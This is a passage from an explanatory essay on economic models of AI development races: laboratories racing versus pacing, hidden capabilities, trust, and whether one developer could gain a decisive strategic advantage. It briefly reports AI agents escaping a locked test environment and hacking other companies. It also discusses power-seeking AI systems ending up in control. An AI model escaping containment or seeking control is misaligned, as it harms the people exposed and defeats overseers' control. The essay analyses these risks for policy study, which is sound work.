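| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
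| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Racing, with early arrival half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Racing, with early arrival twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06 percent still gives a laboratory more computing power for research at the end than it had in total at the start, because computing power that doubles every six months grows almost 2,900-fold in 69 months. The result depends on laboratories buying chips as fast as ever for nearly six years while holding back their research, which is hard to believe of companies that raise money by promising better models.

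The 12-month limit is more realistic for a rule that binds only one country. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the proposal that supplies several of Gan's inputs, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Within that limit, the best common rule lowers the risk to 47 percent. Halving decisiveness lowers it almost as much without any rule. Decisiveness would be lower if customers could easily switch to a laboratory that arrived later.

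### How much of the risk comes from the prize

Racing laboratories go faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard its own work creates. Gan removes these causes one at a time and finds that the effect attributed to each depends on which is removed first.

If a lottery awards the prize regardless of who arrives first, the laboratories cut research to 0.33 percent and the risk drops from 75 percent to 12 percent. A common rule would lower the risk to 6 percent, so competition for the prize accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and following the rule.

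If Gan instead first makes each laboratory count all the hazard from its own work and leaves the contest in place, the threshold falls to 2.75 percent a month, research falls to 3.1 percent and the risk falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that lowers the risk from 33 to 6 percent, which closes only 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

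The effects of the two causes multiply. Counting only a third of the hazard triples a laboratory's threshold, whatever its private reasons for speed, and the other cause multiplies it by 2.75, for a combined factor of 8.25. Removing either cause therefore prevents much of the danger, so the 91 percent figure is not a fixed share of the blame that belongs to the prize.

Adding laboratories raises the threshold from 5.0 percent a month with two to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four, because each laboratory counts a smaller part of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan gives every new laboratory its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed pool. Gan also assumes that the total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory adds its own hazard instead, the contest's part of the threshold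 is highest with three laboratories, and laboratories may put a smaller share into research when there are more of them. The total risk still rises with each added laboratory, up to the five that Gan tried.

### If every finding were public

Gan finds that if each laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. They would work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Extra research by one laboratory would bring everyone's arrival forward. That laboratory would weigh the hazard it added against the time it saved, the same comparison that underlies the common rule.

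A rival that receives the findings is no longer behind, unlike one that only learns how capable each team is, as in Armstrong's model.

In practice, publication would not fully end the contest between laboratories. A delay of a few months gives the publishing laboratory a head start of the same length, and keeping some research private brings the contest back. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, so the AI Futures Project prefers to make all AI research public as part of an international agreement. It is less keen on the United States doing so alone, though it adds that this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. Within one country, it would require companies to publish only their safety research. A company that secretly spent its safety budget on capability work would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

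The model also leaves out the cost of research. If research were expensive, each laboratory would prefer to let the others do it. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, finds that firms may similarly delay deploying AI to learn from their rivals' experiments. It also finds that when there is a first-mover advantage, firms are more likely to deploy too early if their technologies are similar. Publishing findings would make their technologies similar, so laboratories could stop racing to make discoveries but still race to deploy AI.

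### One laboratory's restraint

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. They also favor a public AI project that puts safety first, partly because private firms would respond by slowing down too.

Rivals respond more weakly in Gan's model. If one of the three laboratories adopts the common rule's pace on its own, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds all three. If one laboratory instead cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

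When one laboratory drops back, each of the other two has a nearly even chance of winning. This gives them a reason to speed up, because a head start changes the chances most in an even contest. But each also has more to lose in a disaster. With Gan's inputs, the fear of losing the prize slightly outweighs the temptation to speed up, and the threshold for accepting delay falls from 8.3 to about 7.5 percent a month. If the prize were worth less than three times each laboratory's ordinary business, a small act of restraint by one would make the others speed up.

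A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the common pace wouldn't last either. At that pace a month of delay is worth 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent a racing laboratory would need to accept the delay, so each would gain by breaking the promise.

### Extra safety effort

Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent and then tests what happens if all laboratories must spend more on safety. The risk from racing falls from 75 percent to 67.5 percent at a safety share of 10 percent, and to 53.6 percent at a share of 25 percent. But the laboratories also go faster, raising their research share from 50 percent to 59 and then 75 percent. Because safety research has already removed some of the hazard, delay prevents less of it, so the laboratories accept less delay.

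Better safety research also makes the laboratories race faster. If each month of it produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk at the old pace would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories respond by putting 61 percent of their computing power into research, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk. This is a milder form of the risk compensation described by Stafford and colleagues, because the total risk still falls. The White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed, would have the same effect.

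When laboratories devote 25 percent to safety, they put the rest into research and nothing into serving customers. The laboratories in Gan's model accept this because they earn nothing from customers until the race is over. Real laboratories need that revenue, which would limit how much they could speed up.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". The same passage supplies the assumption that strict supervision could cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan presents the results as one scenario and recalculates the main ones with a full-speed risk of 25 percent. Racing is still several times as risky as a common rule, at 25 percent against 4 percent. But the contest's share of the gap falls to 69 percent if Gan removes the contest first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second,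 so the uncounted hazard matters more on average.

The explanation fails when the risk is below about 12 percent. At a 10 percent risk, a month of delay is worth only 0.63 percent, so discounting and the uncounted hazard are enough to make laboratories race harder than Gan assumes, even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and Gan argues that the probability should be higher under that assumption.

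The 50 percent research share is also an assumption, because Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would pick that share. Discounting and the uncounted hazard supply 0.75 of the 8.3 points required, and κ is set so that the contest supplies the rest. The calculation shows how decisive early arrival would have to be to produce such a race, not that it is that decisive. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces a 50 percent share. Keeping κ at 0.075 in that case gives a faster race, with 95 percent of computing power in research when the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months.

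The assumed share is at least plausible. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 62 percent of its spending on computing power in 2025, and 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include serving free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for research is lower. A racing share of 75 percent would raise the risk only from 75 to 79 percent, and a share of 25 percent would lower it to 66 percent.

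As in Armstrong's model, the laboratories choose only once, so none can respond to a rival during the race. The common rule serves the laboratories' joint profits. It ignores what customers lose by waiting, which would favor a looser rule, and what everyone else loses in a disaster, which would favor a stricter one.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends at the finish, for example because an AI that is better than any human scientist and still under control could help make its successors safe. In another paper, Gan drops this assumption in some tests of a single regulated laboratory. One rule in those tests, which moves computing power from customers to safety research, leaves a 99.25 percent chance of disaster when the danger continues after the finish. If the danger does continue, the common rule's 6 percent chance of disaster covers only the first 69 months.

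## Racing without an end point under a shared risk of disaster

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, released by Fudenberg and Koh in September 2026, models two firms that, unlike Gan's laboratories, can change speed at any moment, earn profits throughout and never reach a finish. In models of endless research races from the 1980s and 1990s, firms could not cause a disaster. In this model they can, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

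### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). One unit of capability is what a firm achieves in a year at full speed. Profit rises with a firm's own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Development itself costs nothing in this model. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. A year of full-speed work then raises a firm's own profit by 35 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. If both firms do this, each firm's profit rises by 22 percent.

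Safety, which can mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances by itself at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can't happen while both firms' capabilities are at or below the level of safety. Once the more capable firm passes that level, the hazard rate of disaster is λ per year. The other firm's capability doesn't affect the hazard, and the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up.

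The racing strategy is to go at full speed in every situation. The pacing strategy depends on a firm's position:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- Level firms race until they reach the safety threshold, and then advance along it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race on, because the wait would cost too much.
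- A leader does whatever pays it best, knowing that the follower will race until the two are level.

### Comparing the two values

If the discount rate is r, an income that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x) today. Suppose the firms start level and exactly on the threshold, and each earns 1 a year at first.

If both pace, each capability grows by g a year, so profits grow at g(α − β), and there is no risk. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard λ adds to the discount rate. The two values are

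pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing forever: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year when g is 0.5. The discount rate drops out because, with a constant hazard, the lost growth and the danger both start immediately.

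A firm can always get at least the racing value by going at full speed, whatever its rival does. So if racing is worth more than pacing, no promise to pace forever can hold, because either firm would do better by breaking it.

A second border determines whether racing can last. Suppose the leading firm is at the threshold and faces a rival that will always race. The leader loses β a year to the rival's progress whatever it does. By pacing, it gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth and avoids the hazard. It therefore slows down alone if λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in the example. The gap between the borders, 0.05, is the value to a firm of its rival also slowing down.

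With a discount rate of 0.5, the three regions look like this:

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing forever | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | 2.50 | 2.86 | Racing only |
| 0.12 a year | 2.50 | 2.38 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 a year | 2.50 | 2.00 | Pacing only |

Even a very high hazard doesn't guarantee that two level firms will be careful, so "pacing only" is a weaker result than it sounds. Level firms that both race face the same hazard, and neither can lower it alone because the other's technology is just as dangerous. Racing everywhere stops being an equilibrium above a hazard of 0.15 only because a firm in the lead would slow down.

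### Recklessness without a prize

At a hazard of 0.05 per year, racing forever carries a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years and makes disaster certain eventually. The firms race anyway because they earn the extra profit before any disaster and discount the future heavily.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that no system of rewards and punishments for past behavior can restrain the firms if the hazard is below the lower border and r + λ exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, r + λ is 0.55 and the bound is 0.5, so endless racing is the only outcome when the firms start level on the threshold. Racing also gives the two firms the largest total profit, so they would choose it even if they could sign a binding contract. The danger then comes from harms the firms don't take into account, such as harm to the public, and an agreement between them would not remove it. Fudenberg and Koh note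 that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted some of this harm.

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but each races if it expects the other to. Suppose the hazard is 0.12 and one firm is on the threshold, a tenth of a unit ahead. If it slows down and its rival paces after catching up, its position is worth 2.48. If the rival catches up and both then keep racing, it is worth 2.37. Racing from the start is worth 2.38, so slowing down is better only if the rival will also pace. Firms can therefore race without a final prize if profit depends on relative position at every moment and each expects the other not to stop.

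A large lead can make the leader less willing to slow down. By the paper's formulas, a leader at this hazard slows down only if it is less than about 0.62 units ahead, or seven and a half months of full-speed work. If it is further ahead, it prefers to race forever, because it would take too long to give up its lead and reach the safe period of joint pacing. Askell and her co-authors expected a leader far ahead of its competitors to have less reason to trade safety for speed. In this model, that holds only when the hazard is high enough for the leader to slow down alone.

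Starting late can also prevent a pause. Two equally advanced firms at the same hazard would pause to let safety catch up only if they were no more than about six weeks of full-speed work above the threshold, which means a pause of less than three months. Otherwise, they would keep racing. At a hazard of 0.3, they would accept a pause of up to 16 months.

### How the threat of renewed racing sustains restraint

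Firms can also base their choices on what has happened before. Suppose each promises to pace as long as both have always paced, and to race forever after any breach. With a hazard of 0.12, a firm that breaks away gets 2.38 instead of 2.50, so it keeps its promise. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, as long as the hazard is no higher than 0.15. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works under more general assumptions about profits. They also show that, for two firms with different profits, it works exactly when each firm values pacing at least as much as racing at every capability level they will reach.

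Above the upper border, a firm that got ahead would rather slow down than carry out a threat to race forever. Pacing is still an equilibrium there, because a leader's own fear of disaster makes it wait for its rival.

If profits grow quickly enough with a firm's own capability, the two firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to race while the other waits, although this is dangerous. This is not possible in the example because its firms discount the future too heavily.

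### What shifts the borders

Faster safety progress lowers both borders, because pacing firms give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower border falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the upper border from 0.15 to 0.06. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research makes laboratories race faster.

If competition strengthens and β rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the lower border falls to 0.05 and the upper one does not change. Firms that mostly take profit from each other gain little from advancing together, so pacing becomes possible at lower hazards. Racing remains an equilibrium over the same range. In Armstrong's race model, by contrast, more enmity never makes the race safer.

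Restraint is also easier if most customers don't need the best technology, as Furman suggests about AI in the Harvard Gazette interview. If this halved α and β, both borders would halve too.

Patience matters only when the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold. For this case, Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising one. If the hazard rises by 0.1 for each unit of distance and racing firms pull half a unit further ahead of safety every year, the danger builds slowly and impatient firms give it little weight. By the paper's formula, the effective hazard is 0.055 at a discount rate of 100 percent a year, 0.104 at 50 percent and 0.147 at 30 percent. Firms with the 100 percent rate race, while firms with either of the lower rates can pace.

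But faster safety progress cannot always end racing. If the hazard in the example rises by less than 0.06 for each unit of distance and firms discount at 50 percent, pacing is never an equilibrium, even as g approaches 1. When g is close to 1, a race pulls ahead of safety so slowly that the danger stays tiny for years.

### Hidden capabilities

All this assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In another version of the model, each firm develops technology internally and deploys it after a fixed lag, and its rival sees the technology only once it is deployed. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival notices. The rival punishes it by racing too, but the firm keeps its lead.

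The longest lag at which pacing can be sustained depends on the hazard. With the example's numbers, the formulas give about 7 months at a hazard of 0.11, 15 months at 0.12 and nearly four years at 0.14. Pacing can be sustained at any lag if the hazard is above 0.15, and at none if it is below 0.10. Racing by two firms that are level is a Nash equilibrium at every hazard and every lag.

These lags look long compared with the months that usually separate an AI model's development from its release. But a firm can detect a rival's progress only if it knows what to look for. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares limits on AI with SALT, the arms-control talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering customers' questions. If firms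 could never see each other's progress, only the highest hazards would hold them back. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to show their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

The model also assumes that a technology creates no risk before deployment. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If AI systems can be dangerous before deployment, a firm that secretly races bears that risk before it earns anything from its lead, which makes cheating less attractive. But it also exposes its rival and the public to a danger they don't know about.

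### When stopping is permanent

Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied two firms that advance at full speed until they stop and can't restart after that. The hazard comes only from developing the technology, so once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

In one of the paper's examples, the market grows at a rate of 0.3 with each year of a firm's progress. The firms split the market according to who is ahead, so a firm one year ahead gets 73 percent of it. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4.

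If level firms could agree on a stopping date, each would count only market growth as a benefit of continuing, because their shares would stay equal. They would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, after about one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster before then.

Without an agreement, each firm considers what it would gain by advancing while its rival stood still. Its profit would rise at a rate of 0.3 from the growing market and another 0.5 from a larger share, so stopping becomes attractive only when the hazard reaches 0.8, after about three and a half years. By then, the chance of disaster is 78 percent.

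The paper proves that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this ceiling. Once there, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will prefer to stop too, since advancing alone is no longer worthwhile. Before the ceiling, if one firm stops, its rival can continue and take its customers. The firms also never stop before the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the start, which here is 1.9 years and a 44 percent chance of disaster. The paper computes an equilibrium in which one firm takes the lead in stopping, and at these values both firms go all the way to the ceiling.

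So the race stays finite under perfect visibility, but it is not safe. The ceiling comes from assuming that a firm treats its rival as standing still when the rival is also racing, a mistake no firm in the model makes.

### When news of a stop is slow

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until the news arrives, the rival keeps developing, so the firm that stopped first falls behind and the hazard continues. If the news is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

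In the paper's main example of delay, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is a constant 1 a year, so both firms would like to stop at once if the other did. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, because racing is so dangerous that even a small chance that the other firm will respond makes stopping worthwhile. With a hazard of 0.55 and a discount rate of 0.5, the threshold falls to 14 months. Delay alone is therefore a serious obstacle only if the firms are impatient and the danger barely outweighs the profit from racing.

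Fast news creates a smaller problem. Each firm would like to stop second, because it gains a lead before it learns that its rival has stopped. In the main example, if the news takes a month on average, stopping second is worth about 0.54 years of current profit more than stopping first. But the firms lose 7.5 years of current profit for each year that both delay stopping, so the loss exceeds the advantage in less than four weeks. More generally, the paper shows that when news is fast, the extra racing beyond the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in the news.

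### Three zones of trust

Delay does more damage when firms also doubt each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or a type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

In the main example, with an average delay of two years, racing forever is worth 1.18 to a firm. Stopping first is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if the rival never stops. Compared with racing forever, stopping first therefore gains 2.07 or loses 0.44, so a firm is willing to do it only if it thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to be rational.

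Stopping together on a date that both expect needs less. A firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped gets 5.45 if the rival is rational, instead of the 10 it would get by stopping on time. It avoids the loss of 0.44 if the rival never stops. Waiting is the better choice only if trust is below 9 percent. The result is three zones:

- **Low trust (below 9 percent).** No rational firm ever stops, and disaster is certain in every equilibrium.
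- **Medium trust (9 to 17 percent).** Rational firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what they expect.
- **High trust (above 17 percent).** Racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium. If trust is 50 percent, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4.4 percent.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can make disaster more likely. It makes stopping first more attractive, but it also reduces the loss from waiting for proof, which tempts firms to keep racing past the shared stopping date. If trust is about 8 percent, rational firms can stop together when the news takes more than 28 months to arrive on average. When the average delay is between 7 and 28 months, firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. So a modest improvement in monitoring could destroy an informal understanding without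 replacing it.

The low percentages come from the extreme hazard in the main example. If α is 0.3, β is 0.1, the discount rate is 0.3, the hazard is 0.35 and the delay averages six months, a rational firm stops first only if trust is at least 61 percent, compared with 8 percent in the main example with the same delay. This milder case also has no middle zone, because a firm loses so little by waiting for proof.

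Disaster can be likely even when trust is high. If each of two firms has a 50 percent chance of being rational, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one never stops, and disaster then follows whatever the other does. The zones describe when rational firms stop, not whether that prevents disaster. Lack of trust is also used to explain real behavior. Lawfare writes that no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

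### How far the assumptions carry the results

The two papers disagree about what a pause achieves. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when development does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a technology that is ahead of safety remains dangerous, but safety eventually catches up. A third possibility is that the danger stays forever at the level the firms have reached. Fudenberg and Koh show that a level firm would then stop only if its profit growth were no higher than

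(rate at which the hazard is rising) / (r + hazard)

In the market example, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while a level firm gains 0.8 from going on, so level firms never do better by stopping. A higher but constant hazard makes stopping even less attractive, because firms that may lose everything anyway have little to protect. The argument for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether stopping removes the danger.

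Both models have only two firms. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it. But if five level firms split the market in the same way, each starts with a smaller share and has more to gain from pulling ahead. This raises the ceiling from 3.5 to 4.3 years and the chance of disaster from 78 to 89 percent. The result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not extend in this way. A third firm that ignored the understanding would set the hazard for everyone once it led, and the others might lose their position and gain nothing from their restraint.

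How much such an outsider matters depends on whether it can advance without the leaders. In the model, a follower goes at full speed whatever the leader does, so a rival six and a half months behind would catch up with a pacing leader in 13 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about six and a half months behind, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If they depend on the leader this much, they would slow down when it did, and the leader would lose less by pacing than the model implies.

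In the model, no one controls the speed of safety progress, g, either. If firms could raise g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the value of pacing would rise from 2.5 to 2.9 for both, so both would have a reason to raise it. But each would receive this gain even if the other paid for the research, so both might spend too little. The model assumes, optimistically, that safety keeps advancing at speed g during a pause. If researchers need more capable models to make progress on safety, a pause would slow them too.

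The assumption that development is free is the one most favorable to racing. If full speed instead costs a firm a fixed share of its income, and half speed costs half as much, pacing can become worth more than racing. At a hazard of 0.05, where the firms raced when development was free, this happens once full speed costs more than about 22 percent of income. Frontier laboratories spend far more than that on development. High costs could also leave only one firm in the race, since a firm that has fallen behind may give up, as in the research races with many prizes, and the leader would then have no rival to wait for.

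## Whether one AI developer could pull away for good

A leader can lose its last rival because catching up costs too much, as in the research races with many prizes. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the one-prize race model, described a more drastic ending in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which one project's AI improves so fast that nobody can catch up or resist, whatever they spend. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". A project that used this advantage to gain and keep ultimate power would become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power at the top of the world.

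KatjaGrace (2014) led an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 7*. By one estimate there, a team with a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. Christiano thought others were more likely to take such a firm's assets by force than the firm was to seize the world's. Christiano also thought a very fast rise in capability could give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. The leading developers of 2026 are much larger than the team in the estimate, but the condition of a very fast rise doesn't depend on size.

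*The Polarity Problem* similarly states that one of several AI systems that seek power for themselves is likely to end up in control if it gains power quickly compared with the time before the next one appears. Whether one developer could pull away for good also depends on how much it can gain before a rival arrives.

### When a lead grows

Let A be a developer's capability, measured for example as the amount of research its AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI helps to improve AI, the speed of improvement depends on A. A common equation for this is

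dA/dt = A^φ

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and φ sets how strongly capability feeds on itself. If φ is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. If φ is 2, doubling A quadruples it, and if φ is 1/2, doubling A adds only 41 percent.

Suppose two developers follow this equation, and the leader starts at 1.21 and the laggard at 1, a lead of 21 percent.

| φ | Capability at time t, from a start of A₀ | What happens to the lead |
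|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (√A₀ + t/2)² | Falls to about 2 percent by time 20 |
| 1 | A₀ × e^t | Stays at 21 percent |
| 2 | A₀ / (1 − A₀t) | The leader is about 7.6 times as capable by time 0.8 |

A developer with capability A has a percentage growth rate of A^(φ − 1). When φ is above 1, that rate rises with capability, so the leader grows faster than the laggard and the lead widens. When φ is below 1, the laggard grows faster.

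At φ = 2, the leader's capability in the formula reaches infinity at time 0.83 and the laggard's at time 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes such a result as a sign that the equation must stop matching reality before capability becomes infinite. The equation may still fit a large part of the rise.

In all three cases, the laggard follows the leader's path after a fixed delay of about 0.2 units of time. A developer six months behind stays six months behind whatever φ is, but φ affects how much the leader gains during those six months.

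### What sets the exponent

Ord gives a version of the equation in which AI does all the research and the amount of computing power stays fixed. The exponent is then 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work at the same time and partly duplicate each other's efforts, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A lead grows if λ is larger than β.

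For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When the AI becomes twice as efficient, the developer has in effect twice as many researchers, which speeds up progress by 52 percent. But each further percentage gain is harder to find, which slows progress by 24 percent. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 15 percent with each doubling, so φ is 1.2 and the lead widens slowly.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the same balance as a reproduction number:

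R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, one improvement leads to a larger one in the next round. This is the same condition as φ above 1, except that Burtsev includes the delay between rounds.

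Burtsev also assumes that research gets harder without limit as a method approaches the best it can do. R then falls below 1 again, and the period in which a lead reinforces itself ends. A new method could start another such period. Whether a developer pulls away for good therefore depends partly on what it can do with its lead before the method reaches its limit.

The equation also assumes that each improvement helps immediately, but a developer has to design, train and test a new model first. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and proves that capability can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. Ord thinks that much shrinkage is highly unlikely, because training a model will always take some minimum time.

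A lead can grow enormously even if every generation takes the same amount of time. Suppose each generation raises a developer's capability from A to A + A². If the leader starts at 1.21 and the follower at 1, the leader is 34 percent ahead after one generation, 64 percent ahead after two and more than six times as capable after four.

The same delay matters more when AI generations are shorter. A rival three months behind is half a generation behind if each generation takes six months, but three generations behind if AI cuts that time to one month. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind in this way, making a winner-takes-all race more likely.

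### What copying does to a lead

So far we have assumed that the laggard learns nothing from the leader. Now suppose copying also raises the laggard's capability, at a rate of m times the gap between them, where m is the speed of copying. If m were 5 and the leader stood still, copying alone would halve the gap every 0.14 units of time.

When φ is 1, copying at this speed cuts the lead from 21 percent to 0.3 percent by time 0.8, and the lead goes on shrinking. When φ is 2, the outcome is different:

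| Time | Leader's capability | Leader ÷ laggard, no copying | Leader ÷ laggard, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | 38 | 7.6 | 1.09 |
| 0.82 | 155 | 28 | 1.33 |

Copying closes the gap as long as the copying speed, m, is higher than the growth rate the laggard would have on its own. At φ = 2 that rate equals the laggard's capability, which passes m = 5 soon after time 0.6. The lead widens from then on, so copying at a fixed speed only delays when the leader pulls away.

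In a comment under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argues that leaks, spying and the ordinary spread of ideas happen at a human pace. If one country advanced at 100 times the normal speed, ideas would not leak out of it 100 times faster. The reader cites AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an essay against the view that gradual progress always leaves several rivals of similar strength.

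The objection is weaker for copying that speeds up as AI advances. If m in the example were always larger than the laggard's capability, the lead would shrink even at φ = 2. A spy who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gets the whole model at once, while learning to build chips or robots takes much longer.

Forethought, a research organization, applied the φ = 2 equation to whole economies. An economy that feeds its output back into AI and robots could grow faster the larger it is, and the largest would eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anybody. But countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc, so if the United States had 25 percent of world output and refused to trade, the other 75 percent could outgrow it. To pull away, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Forethought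 thinks a lead in AI could plausibly lift the United States that high, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. American AI companies would compete to sell advice to, for example, German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a single company is less likely to manage this, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

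Copying also reduces safety. In Burtsev's model, suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 as much further improvement at the same laboratory in the next round and 0.4 as much at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain growth alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but with copying each improvement leads to 1.1 times as much in the next round, so progress accelerates.

Burtsev simulated three closed laboratories, which share little, and three open ones, which share a lot, using numbers chosen for illustration. The closed laboratories drift apart, and the first of them takes 6.1 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. The open ones stay closer together and take 2.8 years, even though Burtsev gave them 20 percent less research effort. Sharing that keeps any one laboratory from pulling far ahead may leave all of them less time to make the technology safe.

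### Why leads in AI have been short

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line and that a leader cannot hold on to its customers. Network effects locked buyers into VHS, but chatbots have few. Users compare cost, speed and style, and can easily switch providers.

Knowledge spreads quickly too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and competitors turned to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers and when developers release open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight model, Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had developed R1.

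Distillation is a more direct kind of copying, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

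Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes a US official as saying Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. ChinaTalk's estimate of how far Chinese laboratories would fall behind without American models to learn from implies that all forms of learning from those models close about half that distance.

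Distillation requires access to the stronger model. A leader could prevent it by keeping its best model for its own research, though it would give up the revenue from selling access. Withholding the model would probably be most tempting once it could greatly speed up research, so past copying may be a poor guide to copying during an intelligence explosion.

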